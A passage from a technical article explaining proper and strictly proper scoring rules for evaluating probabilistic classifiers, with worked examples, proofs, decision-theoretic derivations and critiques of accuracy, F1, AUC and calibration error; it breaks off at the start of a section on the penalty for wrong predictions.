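# Strict and non-strict proper scoring rules for evaluating probabilistic classifiers

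## What do "proper" and "strictly proper" mean?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a predicted probability once the outcome is known. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the rule calculates a score from that 70% and whether it rained. The score is usually a loss, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if predicting the probabilities with which the outcomes really occur gives the lowest possible average loss. It is strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher average loss. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, some wrong predictions have the same average loss as the right one.

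Machine learning needs such rules because many classifiers output probabilities. A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an email or a medical scan, and gives a probability to each possible class. These outputs are hard to grade because the test data contain labels (this patient had a tumour) but no correct probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, name this as the basic difficulty: "there are no ground-truth posteriors", a posterior being the probability of a class given the input. A single patient's outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was the right probability. A good scoring rule gets around this by giving the right probability the best average score over many cases.

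The idea comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that verification schemes gave forecasters a reason to "hedge" or "play the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a squared-error score that removes that reason. I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score in 1952 and, according to Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, even suggested that the funding of the UK's Met Office should vary with it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the general property to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the word "proper" apparently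 dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Leonard Savage tied the rules to the theory of subjective probability in 1971, and the 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's report extended the mathematics to very general kinds of outcome.

### The definitions

Take two classes first and code the outcome as $y=1$ or $y=0$. Let $q$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let $p$ be its reference probability, the one against which $q$ is to be judged. A scoring rule assigns a loss $S(q,y)$. The expected loss is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

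$$\bar S(q,p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

With $K$ classes the prediction and the reference become lists of probabilities, $\mathbf q=(q_1,\dots,q_K)$ and $\mathbf p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$, and the expected loss is

$$\bar S(\mathbf q,\mathbf p)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,S(\mathbf q,i).$$

The rule is proper if

$$\bar S(\mathbf p,\mathbf p)\le \bar S(\mathbf q,\mathbf p)\quad\text{for every }\mathbf p\text{ and }\mathbf q,$$

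and strictly proper, or strict, if the two sides are equal only when $\mathbf q=\mathbf p$. A non-strict rule satisfies the inequality, but for at least one reference distribution some other prediction ties with it. An improper rule breaks the inequality: for at least one reference distribution, some wrong prediction has a lower expected loss than the right one.

Propriety alone is a weak requirement. A rule that assigns zero loss to every prediction, whatever the outcome, is proper because no prediction scores better than the reference distribution. Such a rule is useless, and strict propriety excludes it.

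Differing conventions for sign and scale cause confusion in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequalities are the reverse of those for losses. Scale matters less than it seems to. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which prediction is best.

The term "proper" is used inconsistently. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, define "proper" by a unique minimum and add in a footnote that some authors call such rules strictly proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, reserve "proper" in their introduction for scores that only true beliefs optimise, but a page later they distinguish proper from strictly proper. So the claim that "proper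 scoring rules force honest predictions" may be true under its author's definition but false for the wider class that includes non-strict rules.

### One case under four rules

Suppose the reference probability of class 1 is 0.7, and consider four ways to score a prediction $q$:

- the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$;
- the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the true class;
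- zero-one loss, which is 1 if the class with the higher predicted probability turns out wrong and 0 if it turns out right (its average is the error rate);
- absolute error, $|q-y|$.

At $q=0.7$ the expected Brier score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Prediction $q$ | Brier score | Log score | Zero-one loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
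| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.795 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| **0.7** | **0.21** | **0.611** | **0.30** | **0.42** |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier and log columns bottom out at 0.7 and rise on both sides. They do contain ties of a harmless sort. A prediction of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as 0.9, but neither ties with 0.7, and only a tie with the reference would count against strictness. (The log score separates the two, at 0.693 and 0.765. Strict rules agree about the best prediction and may still disagree about which of two wrong ones is worse.)

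Under zero-one loss, when the reference probability of class 1 is 0.7, every prediction above 0.5 picks class 1 and is wrong 30% of the time, so 0.51 and 1.0 have the same expected loss as 0.7. No prediction has a lower expected loss, so the rule is proper, but the ties make it non-strict. The same holds for $K$ classes, where the expected loss is one minus the reference probability of the class with the highest predicted probability. Gneiting and Raftery give the zero-one score as their example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, with the reward split evenly when several classes tie for the highest predicted probability.

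Non-strict rules also occur outside classification. Bröcker and Smith give the example of scoring a forecast for a continuous quantity, such as temperature, only by the squared error of its mean. The true distribution minimizes the expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same mean, including one that gives zero probability to every temperature that can occur.

Absolute error is improper. Its expected value here is $0.7-0.4q$, which keeps falling until $q=1$, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 should announce 1. In general the slope is $1-2p$, so the best prediction is always 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half, in which case every prediction ties. Even a slight exaggeration lowers the expected error. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster who believes 0.6 but announces 0.65 cuts the expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 but raises the expected Brier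 score from 0.24 to 0.2425.

Improper measures are still in use. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) shows that one of them is hierarchical error distance, which grades an image classifier by how far its top class lies from the true one in a tree of categories. Suppose an image is an elephant with probability 0.4 and one of two breeds of retriever with probability 0.3 each, and let the distance be 1 between the breeds and 4 from either breed to the elephant. Reporting the right probabilities puts the elephant on top, at an expected distance of $0.6\times4=2.4$. Reporting wrong probabilities that put one of the retrievers on top lowers the expected distance to $0.3\times1+0.4\times4=1.9$, which is a better score.

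### Why the Brier and log scores are strict

For the Brier score the proof is a line of algebra. Multiplying out the expected loss and completing the square gives

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, so even a perfect forecaster has this loss, which is 0.21 in the example. The second term is the excess loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$, and it is zero only at $q=p$. Predicting 0.9 when $p=0.7$ adds $0.2^2=0.04$, raising the loss from 0.21 to 0.25, as in the table.

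The version for $K$ classes sums the squared differences over all classes, $S(\mathbf q,i)=\sum_j (q_j-\delta_{ij})^2$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Its expected value is $1-2\sum_j p_jq_j+\sum_j q_j^2$. Subtracting the value at $\mathbf q=\mathbf p$ leaves

$$\bar S(\mathbf q,\mathbf p)-\bar S(\mathbf p,\mathbf p)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(q_j-p_j)^2,$$

again zero only when the two distributions coincide.

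This is the form that Brier used. It runs from 0 to 2, and with two classes it is double the binary formula, so published Brier scores are not always on the same scale. Ferrer and Ramos divide the sum by $K$, which makes the two-class score equal to the binary one. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by saying 0.3 every time. This scores 0.42, twice the 0.21 above. Saying 0.2 every time scores 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is twice $0.1^2$.

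For the log score, $S(\mathbf q,i)=-\log q_i$, the excess loss is

$$\bar S(\mathbf q,\mathbf p)-\bar S(\mathbf p,\mathbf p)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To see that it cannot be negative, use the fact that $\log x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x=1$. Put $x=q_i/p_i$ and sum over the classes with $p_i>0$:

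$$-\sum_i p_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\ge\;-\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)=1-\sum_i q_i\;\ge\;0 .$$

Both steps are equalities only if $q_i=p_i$ for every $i$, so the log score is strictly proper. If a prediction gives zero probability to a class that can occur, the excess expected loss is infinite, which is why the table shows an infinite value for $q=1$. In the example, predicting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.154.

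Both results are special cases of a more general one, that a proper rule is strict exactly when the lowest achievable expected loss is a strictly concave function of the reference distribution, with no straight stretches.

### The reference distribution

The example stipulated that $p$ was 0.7. Much of the literature would call this the true probability. Ferrer and Ramos avoid that term, which they consider ill-defined because outside simulations nobody has access to the distribution that supposedly generated the data. They instead use "reference distribution" for a probabilistic prediction of unseen data that someone obtains by choosing modelling assumptions and fitting them to a dataset. Different assumptions give a different reference distribution, so a classifier can be optimal against one and suboptimal against another.

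None of this affects the definitions. The inequality has to hold for every pair of distributions, and one can check it before seeing any data. Bröcker and Smith make this point and interpret propriety as a requirement of consistency. A forecaster who adopts $p$ can use it to calculate the expected scores of both $p$ and a rival forecast $q$. Under an improper rule, $q$ can have the better expected score even when the forecaster believes $p$. For example, under absolute error, someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects to score better by forecasting 1 than by forecasting 0.7.

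In practice the reference is nearly always the simplest one available, the empirical distribution of a test set, which gives each of its $N$ cases equal weight. The expected loss then turns into an average over cases:

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}S(\mathbf q_t,y_t),$$

where $\mathbf q_t$ is the classifier's output for case $t$ and $y_t$ is the label. Only outputs and labels enter the formula, since the loss depends on the input solely through what the classifier makes of it. Using the log score gives the cross-entropy, which is also the usual objective for training classifiers.

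If every input occurs only once in the test set, its recorded label has a frequency of 1 given that input. Using the empirical distribution as the reference would therefore make the ideal classifier the one that assigns probability 1 to each recorded label. The average test loss is useful because it estimates the loss on future cases, which is how Ferrer and Ramos describe testing, but the estimate is noisy. If the reference probability of class 1 is 0.7 and a test set holds ten independent cases, nine or ten of them will belong to class 1 about 15% of the time, and a classifier that always says 0.9 will then get a better Brier score than one that always says 0.7. With a hundred cases, the chance that the 0.9 classifier scores better falls to about 1%. Strictness is a property of expected loss, so a strictly proper rule can still favor the worse classifier on a small test set.

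### What strictness implies for a classifier

A classifier makes a different prediction for each input, so the definition for a single case has to extend to a whole function. Waghmare and Ziegel state this extension as a theorem. Under a proper rule, a classifier reaches the lowest expected loss if it outputs the reference posterior, the reference distribution of the classes given the input. Under a strictly proper rule, it does so only if its output equals the reference posterior for almost every input, meaning that any exceptions together have probability zero. This is because the total excess loss is the average of the excess losses at each input. None of these can be negative, so the average is zero only if the excess loss is zero at almost every input.

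Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common groups, and class 1 has a reference probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so it occurs 70% of the time overall. One classifier ignores its input and always outputs 0.7, while another outputs the reference probability for each group. The constant classifier has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The second classifier's is 0.20, the average of 0.16 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the constant classifier's error of 0.1 in each group. The expected log score also differs, at 0.611 for the constant classifier and 0.587 for the second. Zero-one loss is 0.30 for both because both always pick class 1, so it doesn't distinguish the constant classifier from the best possible one.

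## Where do non-strict proper rules come from?

The constant classifier in the last example has the same zero-one loss as the better one because both lead to the same choice for every input. Many non-strict rules arise this way. Someone uses the predicted probabilities to choose an action, and the score is the loss from that action given the outcome. Predictions that lead to the same action get the same score, however different they are.

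### Turning a decision into a score

Suppose a user has to choose an action $d$ from a set, and let $C(h,d)$ be its cost when the true class is $h$. The actions need not match the classes. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a brain scan where the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

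A user who takes the prediction $\mathbf q$ at face value picks the action with the lowest expected cost under $\mathbf q$. This is the Bayes decision:

$$d_B(\mathbf q)=\arg\min_d \sum_{i=1}^K q_i\,C(i,d).$$

The score of $\mathbf q$ is whatever that action turns out to cost:

$$C^*(h,\mathbf q)=C\bigl(h,d_B(\mathbf q)\bigr).$$

Ferrer and Ramos introduce proper scoring rules through this formula, on the principle that better probabilities are those that lead to better decisions.

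The proof that $C^*$ is proper takes one line, as Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show. If the reference distribution is $\mathbf p$, then

$$\sum_i p_i\,C\bigl(i,d_B(\mathbf q)\bigr)\;\ge\;\sum_i p_i\,C\bigl(i,d_B(\mathbf p)\bigr),$$

because $d_B(\mathbf p)$ is by definition the cheapest action under $\mathbf p$, and $d_B(\mathbf q)$ is just one of the actions it had to beat. The left side is the expected score of $\mathbf q$ and the right side is that of $\mathbf p$.

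The proof works for any costs, as long as a best action exists, which is always the case when the menu is finite. If two actions are equally good, any fixed way of choosing between them will do. An evaluator can therefore build a scoring rule from a practical problem, and the rule will be proper. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) does this for epidemics, scoring each forecast by the loss from allocating resources in the way that would be best if the forecast were right.

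A finite menu of actions also makes the rule non-strict. There are infinitely many possible predictions but only finitely many actions, so at least two different predictions, $\mathbf q$ and $\mathbf q'$, must lead to the same action and receive the same score whatever the outcome. If $\mathbf q$ is the reference distribution, $\mathbf q'$ ties with it, and one such tie is enough to rule out strictness. The tie doesn't matter to this user, who would take the same action under either prediction.

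### Two actions and the cost threshold

The simplest menu has two actions: act (treat the patient, block the email) or don't. Let class 1 be the condition that calls for action. Suppose the right choice costs nothing, a false alarm costs $c_{\mathrm{FA}}$ and a miss costs $c_{\mathrm{M}}$. Acting has expected cost $(1-q)\,c_{\mathrm{FA}}$ and not acting has expected cost $q\,c_{\mathrm{M}}$, so acting is cheaper when

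$$q>\theta,\qquad \theta=\frac{c_{\mathrm{FA}}}{c_{\mathrm{FA}}+c_{\mathrm{M}}}.$$

This $\theta$ is the cost threshold. If missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, $\theta=1/(1+4)=0.2$, and the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 20%.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024), a paper on forensic evidence, sets the cost of one error to 1 and the other to $\gamma$, and finds that the user should act when the odds are at least $\gamma$. For the doctor, $\gamma$ is 1/4, and odds of 1/4 correspond to a probability of 0.2.

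Meteorologists use a slightly different version, the cost-loss model. Preparing for a storm costs $C$ whether or not the storm comes, and facing it unprepared costs $L$. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, states the resulting policy of preparing whenever the probability of the storm exceeds $C/L$. The formula above gives the same threshold. A false alarm wastes $C$, and a miss costs $L-C$ more than preparing would have, so $\theta=C/(C+L-C)=C/L$. Even a perfectly informed user pays $C$ when the storm comes, but this remaining cost depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't affect which prediction is best.

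Since only the ratio matters, one can rescale the two costs to add up to 2. This gives the elementary score:

$$S_\theta(q,y)=\begin{cases}2\theta & \text{if } q>\theta \text{ and } y=0 \quad\text{(false alarm)}\\ 2(1-\theta) & \text{if } q\le\theta \text{ and } y=1\quad\text{(miss)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), this score is proportional to the economic loss of a user with threshold $\theta$ in the cost-loss model. For the doctor, whose threshold is 0.2, a false alarm scores 0.4 and a miss scores 1.6. If a patient's reference probability of disease is 0.3, any prediction above 0.2 leads to treatment and an expected score of $0.7\times0.4=0.28$, while any prediction of 0.2 or less leads to no treatment and an expected score of $0.3\times1.6=0.48$. A prediction of 0.99 is therefore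 as good as 0.3, and 0.19 is much worse, although 0.19 is far closer to the reference probability.

Setting $\theta=1/2$ gives both errors a loss of 1. The elementary score then becomes zero-one loss, so the error rate is the average loss for a user for whom both errors are equally bad.

For more general menus the average over a test set is the expected cost,

$$\mathrm{EC}=\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}\,P_i\,R_{ij},$$

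where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of action $j$ when the class is $i$, $P_i$ is the frequency of class $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is the fraction of class-$i$ cases that received action $j$. Anyone can compute this number, however the actions came about. Ferrer and Ramos point out that it is a proper score of the probabilities only if the actions are the Bayes decisions.

### Three actions and several classes

Suppose the user can also abstain, for example by passing the case to a human expert. The loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct label and 0.2 for abstaining. Choosing class 1 has expected loss $1-q$ and choosing class 0 has expected loss $q$, so abstaining has the lowest expected loss when $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The table gives the expected losses for a reference probability of 0.7.

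| Prediction $q$ | Decision without abstention | Expected loss | Decision with abstention | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | class 0 | 0.70 | class 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | class 0 | 0.70 | abstain | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | class 1 | **0.30** | abstain | **0.20** |
| 0.9 | class 1 | 0.30 | class 1 | 0.30 |

The extra action changes which predictions tie. An overconfident 0.9 used to tie with 0.7 and now scores worse. A prediction of 0.4, which has the wrong class on top, used to score worse and now ties. The new rule is still proper and still non-strict. (It equals half the elementary score at 0.2 plus half the one at 0.8, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that strict rules are mixtures of elementary scores too.)

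With three classes, each prediction can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one class. Each action's expected cost is a linear function of the probabilities, so the border between two actions is a straight line, and the predictions that lead to a given action form a convex polygon. Zero-one loss divides the triangle into three equal regions that meet at the centre, where each class has probability 1/3. Predictions inside the same region, such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), always get the same score.

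If the user can also abstain for a loss of 0.2, they should choose a class only when its probability is above 0.8, which happens in a small triangle at each corner. Abstaining is optimal in the other 88% of the area. In general, if abstaining has a loss of $c$, the user should abstain whenever the highest probability is below $1-c$.

When different errors have different losses, the borders move and the Bayes decision may not be the most probable class. In the earlier example of the elephant and the two retrievers, the elephant is the most probable class, but the Bayes decision is a retriever when distance is the loss. Hierarchical error distance is improper because it scores the most probable class, and it would become proper if it scored the Bayes decision instead.

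### Every proper rule belongs to a decision

The action can also be a whole probability distribution. If the user announces a distribution $\mathbf d$ and incurs a loss of $-\log d_h$ when the true class is $h$, the expected loss under $\mathbf q$ is $-\sum_i q_i\log d_i$. This is lowest at $\mathbf d=\mathbf q$, by the inequality we used to prove the log score strict. So $d_B(\mathbf q)=\mathbf q$, and the construction gives the log score. If the loss is instead the squared distance between $\mathbf d$ and the outcome, the construction gives the Brier score by the same reasoning.

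Any proper rule can be derived from a decision problem in this way. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) states the general result and calls its proof "somewhat trivial". The action is to announce a distribution, and the loss is the score. Because the rule is proper, announcing the predicted distribution is optimal. This construction is not very informative, since few people are paid to announce distributions.

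Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove a more useful converse for two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that $y=1$, and consider the graph of a proper rule's minimum expected loss, which is the expected loss from predicting $p$ when $p$ is right. If this graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, the rule comes from the decision problem of some agent with finitely many actions. The graph of a proper rule is always concave, so in this case it is the minimum of finitely many lines $r_ip+s_i$. Each line gives one action, with loss $s_i$ if $y=0$ and $r_i+s_i$ if $y=1$. In the abstention example, the graph is the minimum of $p$, $0.2$ and $1-p$. The line $p$ has loss 0 if $y=0$ and 1 if $y=1$, so it represents choosing class 0. The flat line represents abstaining, and $1-p$ represents choosing class 1. The result also covers the useless rule that assigns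 zero loss to everything, which comes from an agent whose only action always has zero loss.

The Bayes-decision construction can produce a non-strict rule even when there are infinitely many actions to choose from. Under absolute error, $|d-y|$, the forecaster can announce any number $d$ between 0 and 1, but 0 or 1 is always a best announcement, as the previous section showed. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) apply the construction to this improper rule and get zero-one loss. They call the operation "properization".

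Properization gives a strict rule when applied to cubed error, $|d-y|^3$. The odds of the best announcement are the square root of the forecaster's odds, so someone who believes 0.7 should announce about 0.60. Properization makes that conversion before scoring, and since different beliefs have different best announcements, no wrong prediction ties with the right one. Strictness depends on whether every change in the prediction changes the best action.

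### Is accuracy improper?

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so by the argument above it should be proper. Much published advice says otherwise. In the blog post *damage caused by classification* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell called accuracy "an improper scoring rule". Brehmer and Gneiting cite his blog when they write that misclassification error is proper, "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere". The current version of the post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), changes the phrase to "not a strictly proper scoring rule" but keeps "Improper" in the title.

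Accuracy can be proper or improper, depending on how probabilities are converted to labels. It compares predicted labels with true ones, so it becomes a scoring rule for probabilities only once that conversion is specified. With a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy is the elementary score at $\theta=1/2$ with the sign reversed, and it is proper. With a cutoff of 0.6 and both errors still counted equally, it is improper. For example, if the reference probability is 0.55, predicting 0.55 gives the label 0, which is wrong 55% of the time, while predicting 0.7 gives the label 1, which is wrong only 45% of the time.

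A misclassification loss with a cutoff of 0.6 becomes proper when its penalties match the cutoff, at 1.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. If the true probability is 0.55, predicting 0.55 then has an expected loss of $0.55\times0.8=0.44$, compared with $0.45\times1.2=0.54$ for predicting 0.7. Parry (2016), in *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification*, shows that one can build a proper rule for any misclassification loss a user defines.

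Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is easy to get wrong in this way. Ferrer shows that its complement, the balanced error rate, is an expected cost in which the cost of an error on a class is proportional to the inverse of that class's frequency. With two classes, putting those costs into the formula for $\theta$ gives a threshold equal to the frequency of class 1. If 10% of cases are positive, balanced accuracy is a proper score of the probabilities with a cutoff of 0.1 but improper with the customary 0.5.

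The cutoff must also apply to the probabilities as the classifier gave them. If the evaluator instead picks the cutoff that gives the best accuracy on the data, halving every probability doesn't change the result, because the best cutoff halves too. The result then measures how well someone could do after choosing a new cutoff, not how well a user would do by using the stated probabilities as they are.

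Harrell supports his claim with a simulation of 400 subjects whose outcomes depend strongly on age and sex. Of the four logistic regressions he compares, the one with the highest accuracy leaves out sex. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy when choosing a model, but it does not show that accuracy is improper. In the formula that generated the data, the probability passes 0.5 at age 50 for women and at about 31 for men. No classifier has a higher expected accuracy than one using those cutoffs, so the model without sex can have the highest accuracy only by chance in a finite sample. Accuracy is especially prone to this because it is discontinuous. As Harrell points out, moving a prediction from just below the threshold to just above it changes accuracy by $1/N$.

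Nobody in this dispute thinks accuracy is a good general measure of probabilities. Brehmer and Gneiting themselves say it has "serious limitations" and cite Harrell for the case against it. Lorentzen (2025) stated the objection more precisely in *SLEP025*, which proposed replacing accuracy with a rescaled Brier score as the default score for classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. He wrote that accuracy is not strictly proper and that the library's version has a 50% threshold built in, but the project rejected the proposal.

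### F1, AUC and calibration error

Unlike the error rate, three other popular measures are not scoring rules, because none of them is an average of losses that each depend on one prediction and one outcome.

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are real) and recall (the share of real positives that the classifier found).
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one, with ties counting half.
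- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin.

The table gives population values of these measures for the two-group example from the previous section, where the reference probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The error rate and F1 use a cutoff of 0.5. Higher is better for F1 and AUC, and lower is better for the rest.

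| Outputs for the two groups | Brier score | Error rate | F1 | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8 and 0.6 (reference)** | **0.200** | **0.30** | **0.82** | **0.62** | **0** |
| 0.85 and 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.08 and 0.06 | 0.605 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

AUC depends only on the order of the outputs. Dividing every probability by ten leaves it at 0.62, but a user with a threshold of one half would then make the wrong decision about both groups. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2026) found that papers at three machine-learning conferences relied mainly on accuracy and AUC, so this problem matters in practice.

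ECE, by contrast, doesn't measure how well a classifier tells the groups apart. Ferrer and Ramos note that any classifier that outputs only the class frequencies gets a perfect ECE of 0, and the classifier that always outputs 0.7 is an example. It therefore ranks ahead of the classifier that outputs 0.85 and 0.55, even though the latter tells the groups apart and has the better Brier score.

F1 can score a wrong prediction above the correct one. Suppose every case has a reference probability of 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, predicting 0.3 labels no cases positive and gives an F1 of 0, while predicting 0.6 labels every case positive and gives an F1 of 0.46. Changing the cutoff does not turn F1 into an expected cost, because the number of predicted positives appears in its denominator. Ferrer shows that if two systems have the same expected cost, under the costs that match F1's numerator, F1 is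 higher for the one that labels more cases positive, whether or not those labels are correct.

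## What makes a proper rule strict?

The rule for the user who can abstain was half the elementary score at threshold 0.2 plus half the elementary score at 0.8. It isn't strict because all predictions between two neighbouring thresholds get the same score. Adding thresholds narrows the gaps, and a rule becomes strict when no gap is left. Mark Schervish made this idea precise in 1989 by writing proper rules for two classes as weighted mixtures of elementary scores. Savage had already described the same rules in 1971 by the shape of a curve. Each description gives a test for strictness, and the two tests are equivalent.

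### Savage's curve

Hold the prediction $q$ fixed and let the reference probability $p$ vary. The expected loss is then a straight line in $p$:

$$\bar S(q,p)=S(q,0)+p\,\bigl[S(q,1)-S(q,0)\bigr].$$

For each prediction $q$, the expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the true probability $p$. Let $L(p)=\bar S(p,p)$ be the expected loss from predicting $p$ when $p$ is the true probability. Under a proper rule this is the minimum expected loss, so none of the lines passes below the curve $L$. The line for $q$ touches the curve at $p=q$, so it is a tangent there. Since $L$ never rises above its tangents, it is concave.

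The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave curve $L$ and draw its tangent at $q$. The height of the tangent at $p=1$ is the loss when $y=1$, and its height at $p=0$ is the loss when $y=0$:

$$S(q,1)=L(q)+(1-q)\,L'(q),\qquad S(q,0)=L(q)-q\,L'(q).$$

For example, $L(q)=q(1-q)$ has slope $1-2q$, and the two formulas give the Brier score, $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$. The curve $-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$ gives the log score, $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$.

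A concave curve can also have corners. At a corner, several lines touch the curve without passing below it, and any of them will do. The elementary score at threshold $\theta$ has the curve

$$L_\theta(p)=\min\{\,2(1-\theta)p,\;2\theta(1-p)\,\},$$

a tent with two straight sides that meet at $p=\theta$. For the doctor with a threshold of 0.2, the tent climbs with slope 1.6 to a height of 0.32 at $p=0.2$ and then descends with slope $-0.4$.

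The excess loss from predicting $q$ when $p$ is right is the vertical gap at $p$ between the tangent at $q$ and the curve. If the two predictions tie, the gap is zero, so the tangent at $q$ also touches the curve at $p$. A concave curve can't go below the chord between two of its points or above its tangent. Here the chord lies on the tangent, so the curve is straight from $q$ to $p$. Conversely, if the curve has a straight stretch, all points inside it share a tangent, and the corresponding predictions tie. So a proper rule is strict exactly when $L$ is strictly concave, meaning it has no straight stretches. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives a short algebraic proof of this equivalence.

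Much of the literature turns the curve upside down. With $\varphi=-L$, the result says that every proper rule comes from a convex function and is strict exactly when that function is strictly convex. Savage called his own version "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one. It allows infinite losses only for outcomes that the prediction had declared impossible. In this notation the excess loss is

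$$\varphi(p)-\varphi(q)-\varphi'(q)(p-q),$$

which optimization researchers know as a Bregman divergence. For the Brier and log scores it reduces to the excess losses derived earlier.

### Schervish's weights

Now give each cost threshold a weight $w(\theta)\ge 0$ and add up the elementary scores:

$$S(q,y)=\int_0^1 S_\theta(q,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The threshold weighting $w$ sets how much each cost threshold counts. The mixture is proper because predicting $p$ minimizes the expected value of every elementary score in it.

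Imagine one user for each threshold. Given a prediction $q$, the users with thresholds below $q$ act and the others don't. If $y=0$, everyone who acted has a false alarm. If $y=1$, everyone who did not act has a miss. The mixture therefore splits into two integrals:

$$S(q,0)=\int_0^q 2\theta\,w(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad S(q,1)=\int_q^1 2(1-\theta)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

With uniform weight, $w(\theta)=1$, these are

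$$\int_0^q 2\theta\,d\theta=q^2,\qquad \int_q^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=(1-q)^2 .$$

A classifier's Brier score is therefore its average loss across all these users, with every threshold counting equally.

With $w(\theta)=\dfrac{1}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$, one factor cancels in each integral:

$$\int_0^q \frac{d\theta}{1-\theta}=-\log(1-q),\qquad \int_q^1\frac{d\theta}{\theta}=-\log q .$$

The log score has a weight of 2 at a threshold of 0.5, about 3.1 at 0.8 and about 50 at 0.01. Its total weight is infinite, so a single confident mistake can have an infinite loss.

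The weighting can also put positive weight on single thresholds, and a weight of 1 on $\theta=1/2$ alone gives zero-one loss. In general, $w(\theta)\,d\theta$ stands for a measure, which can combine weight on single thresholds with a smooth part. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* traces the integral form to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credits Schervish with recognizing it as an integral over decision problems with different costs.

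By Schervish's theorem, every proper rule for two classes is such a mixture, apart from terms that depend only on the outcome and subject to a technical condition about predictions that fall exactly on a threshold. A user whose prediction equals their threshold is indifferent between acting and not. The elementary score here treats them as not acting, while *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* gives them a loss of $2\theta(1-\theta)$ whatever the outcome. Both choices are proper and have the same curve $L$. The single weighting in Schervish's theorem covers only the first choice, so Savage's description, in its rigorous form, applies to a larger class of rules, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. The difference doesn't affect strictness.

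### The penalty for a wrong prediction

The weights also show where the excess loss comes from. Suppose the true probability is $p$ and the classifier predicts $q$. The error affects only users whose thresholds lie between $p$ and $q$, because all other users would take the same action with either number.

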